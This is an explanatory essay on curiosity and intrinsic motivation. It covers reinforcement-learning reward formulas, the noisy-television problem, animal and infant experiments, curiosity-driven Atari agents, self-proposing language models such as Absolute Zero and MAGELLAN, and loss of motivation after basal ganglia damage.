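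Salimans and Chen avoided the problem by recording one successful game. They first placed the system right in front of the key, where a single jump would earn the reward. Once it succeeded often enough, they moved the starting point back a little, and they repeated this until the system was starting from the beginning. On the cliff, this method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the cliff's length, so 20 choices would take about 400 steps. The system could do without curiosity only because a person had already found the way and the game could restart from any moment, advantages that a robot in an unfamiliar building lacks.

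Nagel thinks curiosity helps because many things an animal can observe are connected, directly or indirectly, with what it needs. An animal that learns its way around before it gets thirsty may already know where the water is. To build something similar into a machine, engineers need a way to calculate what is worth learning.

### Counting and surprise

One simple method is to count visits. The system gives itself an intrinsic reward that falls each time it returns to the same state:

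r = β / √N(s).

Here N(s) is the number of times it has visited state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This works well in a small grid. But a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every image would count as new unless the robot could group similar ones. Counting also ignores how much there is to learn in each state, so a robot would get the same bonus for its first visit to an empty cupboard as for its first visit to a library.

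Another method is to reward prediction error:

r = (x − x̂)²,

where x̂ is the system's prediction and x is what it observes. Oudeyer and colleagues describe robots that use one component to predict what will happen and another to predict how large the first component's error will be. The robot then chooses the action with the largest expected error. This can work well when the robot can eventually learn to predict everything and any noise is similar everywhere.

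In less orderly surroundings, the robot can get stuck. Static on a television screen stays unpredictable however long the robot watches, so a robot that sought prediction error might never look away. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. The robot can also get stuck on something that isn't random. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine a robot that repeatedly runs into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would require exact knowledge of the robot's body and the wall.

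In 1990, Schmidhuber used prediction error as a curiosity reward. He later recognized that this wrongly assumes a predictor will improve wherever its error is high. Nagel notes that systems do better when they try to predict lasting features of their surroundings instead of raw sensations. That would help a robot watching static, since it could learn that the screen is on and ignore the individual dots. It might not help with a die, because the number that lands face up is a lasting feature that the robot still can't predict.

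### Measuring what the system learns

A better measure would distinguish surprise from learning. Suppose someone tosses a coin the learner knows to be fair. The result is surprising, but the learner finds out nothing new about the coin. Now suppose the coin has either two heads or two tails, and the learner considers both equally likely. The first toss is just as surprising, but afterwards the learner knows which coin it is.

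Information gain measures this change in belief. If h is a hypothesis and x is a new observation, the gain is

Σ p(h|x) log₂[p(h|x) / p(h)],

where the sum covers all the hypotheses. For the fair coin, the probabilities don't change, so the gain is 0. For the other coin, the probability of the correct hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 1, and the gain is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. A second toss would add nothing.

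To choose by this measure, the learner has to estimate the gain before making the observation. *Episodic curiosity for avoiding asteroids* gives the example of someone who hasn't ridden a bicycle for years and isn't sure how well they can still ride. They would learn a lot by trying, unless the bicycle was defective, because then they couldn't tell whether a fall was due to the bicycle or their lack of skill. The estimate also depends on which hypotheses the learner can consider. Schmidhuber points out that the digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, although a short program can calculate all of them.

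Schmidhuber's own measure is compression progress. He treats learning as finding a shorter description of everything the system has experienced. Newton's law of gravity, for example, allows a short description of a great many observations of falling apples. The intrinsic reward is the number of bits that an improvement saves:

r = C(old, h) − C(new, h).

h is the system's history, and C is the number of bits that the old or new version of its compressor needs to describe that history. If a learner discovers the pattern of the tides and can describe its records in 6,000 bits instead of 10,000, it earns a reward of 4,000. It earns nothing from static, because static has no pattern that would shorten its description. Both versions have to describe the same history, since otherwise the system could appear to improve just by moving on to simpler data.

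On this account, something is interesting only while the learner is getting better at it. Schmidhuber recalls learning to juggle as an adult and noticing in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress. He thinks the same principle explains why people tire of a song after hearing it ten times in a row, and why they may dislike one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality.

Oudeyer and colleagues use a more practical measure, learning progress:

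r = average error earlier − average error now.

To see the difference from prediction error, suppose a system can choose among three things to read. It has sampled each one and recorded its average error at the start and end of the sample.

| Source | Error at first | Error later | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page it has memorised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A textbook | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Static | 1 | 1 | 0 |

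A system that seeks prediction error chooses the static, where its error is highest both times, while one that seeks learning progress chooses the textbook. As it continues to read, its error might fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.38, so its progress would drop to 0.1 and then to 0.02. Another book that offered progress of 0.05 would then be the better choice. The system can therefore move from easier to harder material without a teacher to set the order.

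Comparing a robot's recent prediction errors with earlier ones only makes sense within one kind of activity. Suppose a robot has an error of 0.9 when it tries to grip objects and 0.2 when it follows a moving face. If it compared each error with the one before, switching from gripping to following would look like progress of 0.7, although the robot had learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues found that this could make a robot keep switching activities. Their solution puts all the robot's memories in one group at first, then divides them into more groups as they accumulate. Each group has its own predictor and list of errors. The robot typically averages about 25 errors in a group and compares the result with the same average 15 predictions earlier.

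Learning progress still has weaknesses. A book that is too advanced may give an error of 1 at both times, just like static. The system might be able to learn from the book after studying the textbook, but it would find this out only if it tried again, so an occasional random choice would help. A system could also make steady progress on something pointless, such as memorising a telephone directory. Compression progress is less vulnerable to this because numbers that follow no rule take up about as much space in the system's memory as in the directory. But neither measure distinguishes useful patterns from useless ones.

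Curiosity rewards are also hard to learn from. A source becomes less rewarding as the system masters it, so an estimate of its value based on past rewards will be too high. Schmidhuber adds that measuring an improvement may take a long time, so the reward may arrive long after the action that led to it. He says traditional reinforcement learning methods do not guarantee the best behaviour under these conditions.

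### Seeking control instead of knowledge

Some researchers reward a system for being in a position to influence its surroundings. They call this empowerment, and Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

A is the system's action, S′ is the next state, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results the system can bring about. It is 2 bits in the middle of a grid, where the system can move to any of four squares, and 0 at the bottom of a hole that the system can't climb out of.

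A system can also consider several actions together. Belikov describes a world in which the system makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and then sees a 1 if they were different and a 0 if they were the same. If the first choice was random and the system considers only the second, the second appears to have no influence on the result. But the two choices together determine the result, so the two-step empowerment is 1 bit. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the resulting behaviour as moving towards states from which the system can reach the most other states within its planning horizon.

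Static would not attract this system, because nothing it did would control the pattern on the screen. But it could get stuck on a toy such as a switch with 1,024 settings, which offers 10 bits of empowerment, five times as much as the middle of the grid. Belikov compares this to people's fondness for computer games. He also describes two systems that could both get a high reward by sending each other random messages and receiving predictable replies.

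Belikov thinks that all intrinsic rewards based on information can trap a system in some such way, and that the solution probably has to come from the system's surroundings. If every action used energy and a robot's movements became unreliable when its energy ran low, the robot would have to leave the switch from time to time and recharge to keep its influence. Other systems might also get in its way, although two systems could end up each keeping their own toy. Belikov proposes these remedies for testing, so they are not yet evidence that a system would learn anything more useful.

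Empowerment differs from curiosity in the sense used here. A system that already knew everything about its surroundings would have nothing left to learn, but it could still prefer an open field to a hole.

### Curiosity as a means

So far, the system has received a reward for learning, or for control, whether or not either helps it with anything else. But a system could also investigate the world because it expects the results to be useful. The value of information is the amount by which an observation would improve its decisions on average:

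value of information = average result if it looks first − average result if it chooses now.

Suppose that a bear can visit one of two berry patches. The near patch always has 5 kilograms of berries. The far patch has 12 kilograms with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise has none, so it averages 3.6. Without more information, the bear should go to the near patch. If it could first see the far patch from a hill, it would go there only when there were berries, and would average 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.1 kilograms. That is 2.1 kilograms more than it would get without the view, so the view is worth 2.1 kilograms. If the near patch always had 12 kilograms, the view would be worth nothing, because it could never change the bear's choice.

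Now suppose there is no hill, and the amount of berries in each patch stays the same from day to day for ten days. If the bear always goes to the near patch, it will get 50 kilograms. If it tries the far patch on the first day and then goes to whichever is better, it will get an average of 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 45 = 67.5 kilograms. The bear would try the far patch only to get more berries, though someone watching might think it was curious. On the last day, it would not go to an untried patch with such a low average, because it could no longer use what it learned.

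A very capable system may not need to value discovery for its own sake. It would probably have to notice what surprised it and investigate until it had an explanation, but it could do so because explanations help it achieve its other goals. Similarly, a delivery robot with no survival instinct could avoid lorries because a crushed robot can't deliver parcels. People investigate things and avoid danger partly because of drives they inherited, but a machine may behave the same way without such drives.

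In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the writer Gwern treats curiosity as something a system learns only when it helps to increase reward. The system's surroundings must be new enough to be worth exploring but predictable enough to learn from. The system must also be able to remember what it finds, use it, and live long enough for the exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern observes that plants are never curious and that the young are more curious than the old.

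Machines can avoid some of the conditions that make curiosity useful to animals. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. Engineers could give a new robot cat everything that earlier ones had learned. The robots could also pool their experience, practise in simulations or learn from recordings of people. Gwern thinks that a system trained in enough different simulations could learn to explore in the way that best serves its goals while placing "zero intrinsic value on information".

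A group of machines can explore even if none of them is curious. Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that ore is in a northern valley, a 30% chance that it is in an eastern one and a 10% chance that it is in a western one. An engineer could send 60 robots north, 30 east and 10 west, each programmed to act as if its valley were certain to contain the ore. Each robot would dig in only one valley, but the group would explore all three. Researchers call this method posterior sampling.

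Gwern also says that occasional random actions work surprisingly well for exploration. They do in many games, but a million robots exploring a cliff with 40 choices would need about a million random tries each, even if they shared everything they learned. Something would still have to direct their attention, though human recordings or a sensible division of labour among the robots could do that.

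### The case for building curiosity in

To calculate the value of information, the bear needed to know how likely the far patch was to have berries and what it would do in each case. A young animal knows very little about its world and can't foresee most of the decisions it will have to make. If it investigated only when it could show that the results would be useful, it might never learn enough to make the calculation.

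Schmidhuber accepts that an ideal learner with unlimited computing time would discover when curiosity was useful. Real systems have limited time, and discovering this from scratch could take too much of it. He therefore proposes building curiosity in, especially for systems that rarely get an outside reward. This assumes that a better understanding of the past will help with future tasks. He deliberately sets aside the possibility that curiosity could be harmful.

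In 2010, Satinder Singh and colleagues made an evolutionary version of this case, arguing that limited learners can do better with a built-in intrinsic reward than with one given only for ultimate success, because it leads them to learn things that will be useful later. In Nagel's summary, intrinsic motivation leads them to acquire "readily available building blocks" for more complex actions. A child who has played with lids and boxes may later open a food container without learning each movement while hungry. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point, that natural selection can favour curiosity for the skills it produces, even when curiosity has no immediate benefit.

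On this view, a built-in reward for learning is a rule of thumb. The animal doesn't need to estimate how useful each discovery will be, because learning has usually helped its ancestors over many generations. Gwern could accept this for animals and still doubt that it applies to machines, which can inherit what earlier machines learned. His argument is strongest where that knowledge still applies. A robot exploring a newly discovered cave may get little help from its predecessors' experience, although it could inherit a good method of exploring caves.

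Such a method might not involve valuing knowledge. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* argues that in animals a signal of ignorance directly triggers urges to approach, sniff or look, and that the resulting learning is rewarding. A rat can explore a new maze without thinking about what it knows or asking itself a question. Similarly, the function of hunger is to get an animal to take in nutrients, but a hungry animal may simply want to eat what is in front of it. Monkeys and pigeons will give up some reward to find out whether a reward is coming, even when they can't affect it, which suggests that the drive to find out doesn't depend entirely on having a use for the answer.

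A machine could likewise investigate unfamiliar things out of habit, because its past training had rewarded doing so. It would not have to calculate that the information was useful, or want knowledge for its own sake.

### How the difference affects behaviour

These kinds of curiosity can look identical while a system is learning something useful. Two students may both work hard at mathematics, one because it is interesting and the other to get a good grade. They start to behave differently when the exam is over, or when an interesting topic won't be on it.

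| Situation | Investigates because information is useful | Gets satisfaction from learning itself | Investigates from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer can't affect any of its decisions | Ignores it | Investigates if it expects to learn | Investigates if the situation resembles its training |
| Finding out costs more than the answer is worth to its task | Stops | May continue | May continue |
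| It has finished its task and expects no others | Stops | Continues while there is more to learn | Depends on what usually triggers the habit |
| The answer will be useful, but nobody could have foreseen this | Probably misses it | May already have found it | May already have found it |

A system that seeks only useful information is therefore easier to keep on task, but it will miss discoveries whose value it can't predict. It may also be very persistent. If its goal is difficult and the stakes are high, a lot of information could be worth having, so it might investigate more than a mildly curious system would.

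Built-in curiosity can distract a system from its work. Engineers usually add the two kinds of reward together:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward.

Suppose that a cleaning robot can get a reward of 2 by cleaning a room or make learning progress of 0.3 by taking apart a radio. If learning progress has a weight of β = 10, the radio is worth 3, so the robot chooses it over the room. When its progress drops to 0.1, the radio is worth only 1 and the robot goes back to cleaning. With β = 5, the radio would have been worth 1.5 at first, and the robot would have cleaned the room first. The same balance between reward and learning determines how much danger the robot will accept to learn something. A system that wants information only for its uses has no separate curiosity to balance against reward, but it still has to judge whether the benefits of the information justify the risk.

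Rewarding a system for learning progress doesn't guarantee that it will come to value learning. The CoinRun agents showed that a reward can produce a tendency towards something that merely accompanied it in training. If a robot made learning progress only in new rooms, it might come to value opening doors and keep opening them after it had seen every room. Engineers could test for this by giving the robot a choice between a closed door to a room it knew well and a new object in the room where it was standing.

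Only some of these routes to curiosity are available to a system with no other goals. Information is useful to the bear because the bear wants berries. If it wanted nothing, every outcome would be equally good, so information couldn't improve its decisions and would have no value. A system with no other goals would gather data only out of habit, because someone else directed it to, or because it wanted to learn for its own sake.

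## What have experiments on curiosity found?

To show that an animal explores out of curiosity, an experimenter has to rule out other reasons, such as hunger or fear. Engineers can isolate the effect of curiosity in a machine more easily, by removing its curiosity reward and repeating the same training. Experiments on animals and people are therefore good evidence that curiosity exists, but experiments on machines are better evidence of how much a learner gains from it.

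### Monkeys and rats

Hull's drive theory implied that an animal learns a response only if the response reduces a drive such as hunger. In 1950, the American psychologist Harry Harlow and two colleagues reported an experiment that was hard to reconcile with this. They left a mechanical puzzle with a pin, a hook and a hinged cover in the cages of four rhesus monkeys for 12 days. The monkeys learned to open it even though they got no food for doing so. In later tests, they did much better than four monkeys that had been given the puzzle only in pieces. When the researchers put food inside the puzzle, the monkeys made more mistakes.

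Harlow proposed that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things, which may be true but mostly names the behaviour rather than explaining it. In a related experiment, monkeys kept opening a puzzle for hours after they had learned how, which would be surprising if they only wanted to learn. They may have enjoyed handling the parts, or had little else to do in a bare cage. The experiments show that monkeys can acquire a skill without a food reward, but not that they need curiosity to acquire it, since monkeys also learn to open things for raisins.

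Michael Chance and Allan Mead reported in 1955 that hungry rats would put off eating to investigate changes in their surroundings. The rats might have done this for safety, because an animal can't watch for predators with its head in a food bowl.

A stronger test of curiosity is to make exploration painful. Warden's *Animal Motivation* describes a method that psychologists at Columbia University used to compare the strength of animals' drives. A rat had to cross an electrified grid to reach food or water, and the researchers counted how often it crossed. In 1930, Henry Nissen put a maze with unfamiliar objects on the other side. Rats accepted the shocks to reach the maze, though they crossed far less often than hungry rats did for food. A rat might also cross just to leave its starting compartment, so the crossings are evidence of a drive to explore only if rats cross more often for the maze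 than for an empty box.

### People and infants

Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan (2016) tested whether people would risk pain for information they couldn't use. Students waiting for what they thought was the real experiment had ten trick pens in front of them, and knew that some would give a shock when clicked. For one group, five pens had red stickers, which meant a shock, and five had green stickers, which meant no shock. For the other group, all ten had yellow stickers, which meant either could happen. The students who knew what each pen would do clicked about three on average, one green and two red, while those who didn't know clicked about five.

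In another experiment, participants could press 48 buttons that each played the sound of either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. Those with mostly unlabelled buttons pressed about 39 and felt worse afterwards than those with mostly labelled buttons, who pressed about 28.

Boredom explains some of this, because people also clicked pens that they knew would hurt. But the labels made a difference, and the answers were useless to the students, so they were not investigating for some further purpose. Their behaviour also fits a reward for information gain better than a reward for learning progress. Clicking a yellow pen shows what that pen does but doesn't help much in predicting the next one, so a reward for learning progress would soon fade, while a reward for information gain would continue from pen to pen.

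Infants seem to prefer moderately surprising events. Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin (2012) showed 72 infants aged seven or eight months animations of objects appearing from boxes. They calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal learner that had kept count of the earlier ones. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising.

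This would be expected if infants sought learning progress. However, the researchers measured surprise and attention, not what the infants learned. The infants might instead have looked away from surprising events because those events were tiring to follow.

In all these experiments, the experimenters supplied the puzzles, mazes and pens, but the animal and human subjects judged what was interesting by their own standards. None of the experiments compared these subjects with otherwise identical learners that had no curiosity.

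### Game-playing agents with a curiosity reward

In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) argues that curiosity helps machines with problems where rewards are rare or deceptive. A deceptive reward is one that leads the learner away from a better result.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studied rare rewards in a version of the video game *Doom*. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms connected by corridors. It got a reward of 1 for finding the vest and nothing otherwise, and each attempt ended after 2,100 steps.

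The curiosity reward was the error in predicting selected features of the agent's next view. To select the features, one network learned to identify the agent's action by comparing the views before and after it. The network had to keep track of things like walls, which shift in the view when the agent turns, but it could ignore leaves moving in the wind. A second network then predicted only the features that the first network used.

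When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, it always learned to find the vest with the curiosity reward and never without it. This remained true when random noise covered 40% of what the agent saw. When the researchers gave it random numbers as its extra reward instead, it never reached the vest, so the benefit came from what the curiosity reward measured.

When it started 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs. The researchers ran each method three times, so this presumably means two runs out of three. They also quote results for a different learning algorithm, which averaged 26% on the 270-step task without any curiosity reward, although its median was zero. Curiosity therefore helped greatly on this task, but a learner could sometimes succeed without it.

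Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward except curiosity. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying sent it back to places it already knew. It then came to a pit that it could cross only with a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. It had never seen anything beyond the pit, so it had received no curiosity reward that could have taught it to make the jump.

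Curiosity could also make the agent worse. An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. After more training there with only the curiosity reward, it covered 98. The researchers think it got stuck at a hard point where everything within reach was familiar, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its earlier skills decayed.

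### Curiosity alone, and the television test

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents didn't receive the score, which the researchers used only to measure how well the agents played. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can give away the task. In some games, an agent that simply tries to stay alive will get a high score.

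The agents scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they represented what they saw. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The pattern becomes more complicated as bricks disappear, so an agent that looks for surprises will keep hitting them and scoring points. Losing the game brings back the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times.

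The agents were not rewarded for winning, though. In *Pong*, a simple version of table tennis, the rallies got longer while the scores levelled off. When curious agents controlled both sides, the rallies eventually became so long that the program running the game malfunctioned. In some other games, the agents did worse than random play.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often matched the score because of how people design games. A good designer puts new things where the player should go next and makes the game harder gradually. So even without learning from the score, the agents were guided by a planned sequence of challenges. Curiosity might be less reliable in places that weren't designed to guide a learner, such as a forest or a building site.

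The researchers also tested the noisy-television problem in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the end. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while a curious agent typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. One of the two versions tested used the same filter as Pathak and colleagues. This filter can remove leaves in the wind, because the agent has no influence over them, but it can't be relied on to remove the television, because the agent's own action changes the picture. The agent can therefore produce its own surprises and be rewarded for them without learning anything useful.

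### *Montezuma's Revenge*

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, also from 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues tried to avoid the television problem by changing what the agent had to predict. They gave one network random settings and kept them fixed, so it always turns the same picture into the same list of meaningless numbers. A second network learns to predict that list from the pictures the agent sees. Its predictions become accurate for pictures like those it has often seen and stay inaccurate for unfamiliar ones, so its error measures how new a picture is.

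The agent no longer has to predict what will happen next, so it gets no extra reward just because the result of an action is random. It might still be drawn to a television that kept showing new films, since each picture would be unfamiliar.

The researchers added this reward to the score in six Atari games that are hard to explore. They compared the agent with one that received only the score and one with a more ordinary curiosity reward based on predicting the results of its actions.

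| Game | Score with random network distillation | Score without curiosity | Score with ordinary prediction error | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

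The new reward made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents did worse with the ordinary curiosity reward than with no curiosity reward. The game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because the unpredictable crossing had the same effect as the television.

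The better agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, but it rarely finished the level. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last room is behind two doors, so the player must leave two easier doors shut even though opening them would bring points immediately. Those points are a deceptive reward, and the curiosity reward was too small to outweigh them. Once the agent had collected the points it knew how to get, it tended to do dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues think this may be because such moments were rare in its experience.

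Curiosity was not necessary for a high score in this game. Salimans and Chen had already trained an agent to reach one without it, by starting from a recorded game. The curious agent had no recording, but it had the points the designers placed along the way and about two billion frames of practice.

Later programs have outperformed these agents. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) reports better results than both random network distillation and the method of Pathak and colleagues on the ten Atari games hardest to explore. Its method uses a single prediction error both to build a model of the world and to reward curiosity. Agent57, which DeepMind announced in 2020, was the first program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It also had rewards for novelty, one of which used random network distillation.

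Go-Explore, by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, used no curiosity reward. It recorded the places it had reached, returned to one of them, and explored from there, using random actions in the original version. It scored far higher than random network distillation on *Montezuma's Revenge* and also made progress on *Pitfall!*. Its designers still had to give it a rule for choosing where to return, which favoured places it had rarely visited, but they did not have to train it with a reward for finding new ones.

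### Language models that write their own problems

Curiosity can also direct what a system practises. Developers often improve a language model's reasoning by rewarding correct solutions to problems with known answers. People usually choose these problems, but in *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own.

The same model acts as proposer and solver. Its problems are all about short computer programs and come in three types. If a program doubles a number and adds 1, the solver might have to work out what it returns for 3, find an input for which it returns 7, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Ordinary software runs the programs and checks the answers, so the solver's reward doesn't depend on the model's own assessment of its answers.

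The proposer's reward is meant to reflect how much the solver could learn from a problem. The solver tries each problem several times, and if p is the proportion of successful attempts, the reward is

r = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and r = 1 − p otherwise.

With eight attempts, the rewards would include these:

| Successful attempts | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
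| 8 | 0 |

The proposer therefore gets the most reward for problems that the solver can only just solve. As the solver improves, problems that used to be hard bring less reward, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

This reward is easier to calculate than learning progress, because it needs only the solver's present success rate. But a low success rate doesn't guarantee that the solver can improve. The system runs each program twice and rejects it if the results differ, which removes most problems with random answers. Like the noisy television, some problems with fixed answers might still produce a reward without the solver learning anything. For example, a program could scramble a very long number and return whether the result was odd. A solver that couldn't follow the scrambling would guess correctly about half the time, and the proposer would get a reward of about 0.5.

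The method raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable settings) from 40.2 to 50.4 across coding and mathematics tests. Its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6, and its mathematics average from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on problems about programs. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected.

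Larger models gained more. Related coding models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7 and 13.2 points, respectively. A weaker model from another family, Llama 3.1, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained with an existing method that used human-selected problems.

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out how much the learnability reward contributed. They used a general 7-billion-parameter model that had scored 39.8 before training.

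| Version | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 46.8 |
| No training for the proposer | 45.4 |
| Proposer doesn't see earlier problems | 43.8 |
| Only problems about predicting outputs | 43.3 |

Without any reward for proposing learnable problems, the model still gained 5.6 points, compared with 7 for the complete system, so the reward helped but was far from necessary. Showing the proposer some of its earlier problems and instructing it to write something different mattered more. That instruction is also a standard for what is worth practising, but people wrote it into the prompt.

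"Zero data" here means that nobody supplied practice problems for this stage of training, so the model proposed its own. The model had already learned from a large amount of text and computer code. People also chose the three types of problem, wrote the prompts, provided the software that checked the answers, and decided how to reward the proposer.

### Choosing among thousands of goals

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses learning progress itself, which is difficult to measure when there are many goals. A system with 25,000 goals would spend longer testing itself on all of them at regular intervals than it would spend training. If it updates its estimates only for the goals it has just practised, it will have no information about most of the others.

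Their solution is to have a language model predict its own chance of success. The system compares its current prediction for a goal with what an older version of the predictor would have said:

progress = |chance of success now − chance of success earlier|.

If the predicted chance of growing a lion rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the progress is 0.3. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 counts as the same amount of progress, so the system also returns to goals it is forgetting. Because the predictor works from the wording of the goals, practice at growing a lion can change its estimate for growing a tiger. The system chooses some goals at random and the rest in proportion to their progress.

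Gaven and colleagues tested this in a small text game, with a language model of 248 million parameters as the agent. It could pick up objects, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because something necessary was missing, and about 25 (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore. Over all 500,000 attempts, an agent choosing goals at random would try to grow a carnivore only about 500 times.

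MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category, and no other method tested did so without help from experts. But a method that measured progress over groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN when experts had sorted the goals for it. One group contained all the impossible goals, so the system could quickly learn to avoid them, whereas MAGELLAN had to learn which goals were alike. In this experiment, learning progress replaced only some of the knowledge an expert would have provided.

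When the researchers replaced all the goals with new ones, MAGELLAN did better than the other methods without expert help if it was already making progress on similar goals. If it had stopped making progress on any goal, its past estimates didn't help it choose among the new ones. In that case, the expert-defined groups helped the method that used them find a learnable goal sooner.

People supplied more of the standard for MAGELLAN than for *Absolute Zero*, because MAGELLAN selects goals from a list instead of inventing them. People also built the game and the test of success. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small model and controlled setting to real-world learning.

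The two systems also differ in whether training rewards the model itself for seeking out what it can learn. In MAGELLAN, a formula picks goals the agent can learn from, and the agent is rewarded only for reaching them. In *Absolute Zero*, the same network proposes and solves problems, and it is rewarded for proposing learnable ones, so it could in principle develop a preference for them. Its proposals alone would not establish this, because it is prompted to write them. A better test would be to give the trained model free time and a choice of activities, as Harlow gave his monkeys, and see whether it still looked for problems it could only just solve.

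## What happens to human and animal intelligence when motivation is lost?

Engineers can remove a machine's curiosity reward for an experiment, but researchers cannot do the same to a person's motivation. However, a few rare brain injuries destroy most of a patient's motivation and leave much of the intellect intact. Geneticists have also bred mice that cannot make dopamine, the chemical messenger most closely linked with seeking rewards. If intelligence depended on motivation from moment to moment, these patients and mice should lose both together.

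### Mice without dopamine

Mice that cannot make dopamine stop eating unless researchers give them L-dopa, a drug the body turns into dopamine. They also build fewer nests, and L-dopa reverses this too, according to *Peptide YY Causes Apathy-Like Behavior via the Dopamine D2 Receptor*. The mice might ignore food because they no longer enjoy it, cannot learn where it is, or feel no urge to get it.

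In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) tried to separate these explanations using a T-maze, in which a mouse runs along a corridor and turns left or right to find food. With L-dopa, the mice did about as well as ordinary ones. But L-dopa could have restored enjoyment, learning and the urge to seek food all at once. Testing the mice without L-dopa would not have helped either, because a mouse that doesn't look for food never finds out where it is.

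The researchers solved this problem with caffeine, which made the mice active, so they could learn about the maze while their brains contained no dopamine. When the researchers gave them L-dopa on a later day, the mice knew where the food was. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them. Kent Berridge's commentary on the experiment, *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), connects the result with his distinction between wanting and liking.

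These mice learned, so dopamine cannot carry the only signal that brains can learn from. Other signals may have served the same function. Or the mice may have learned only to predict that one arm of the maze contained food, as a model-based system might, and used the prediction once they wanted to eat. Either way, they learned about a reward before they had the normal motivation to pursue it.

However, the mice needed something, in this case caffeine, to get them moving. Motivation normally does this, which brings an animal into contact with things it can learn about. A T-maze is also a very simple problem. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, a review of work on animals and people, reports that disrupting the brain's motivation circuits makes animals less willing to work for outcomes and worse at learning from them.

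### People who act only when prompted

Damage to the basal ganglia can similarly leave people able to think normally but unlikely to act on their own. These structures deep in the brain help to start actions and form loops with the front of the cortex. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) described three patients with damage on both sides, mainly in the globus pallidus. They had little or no trouble moving and their intellectual capacities were normal, but they did almost nothing until someone prompted them.

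*Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) defines the syndrome as a lack of spontaneous thought, action and feeling that outside stimulation can completely reverse. Patients typically say their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them.

Bernard Baars retells some cases of lost motivation in *Empty mind* (2002). A businessman suffered brain damage after a wasp sting and then did almost nothing all day, but he could still play bridge at a high level when someone got him started. His condition surprised him, but he wasn't bored by it. Another patient lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth and explained that he was waiting for a light. A third stood with his hands on a lawn mower for 45 minutes, unable to begin, until his son told him to move.

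The neurologist Michel Habib describes two more patients in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004). A retired police officer never asked for food, even after 24 hours without any, and ate dishes he used to dislike as contentedly as his old favourites. A university professor who used to start work at three in the morning now had to force himself to get up. He would sit silently in front of his neurologist until he heard a question, then answer it briefly and sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always said he had been thinking about nothing. He stayed this way for more than seven years.

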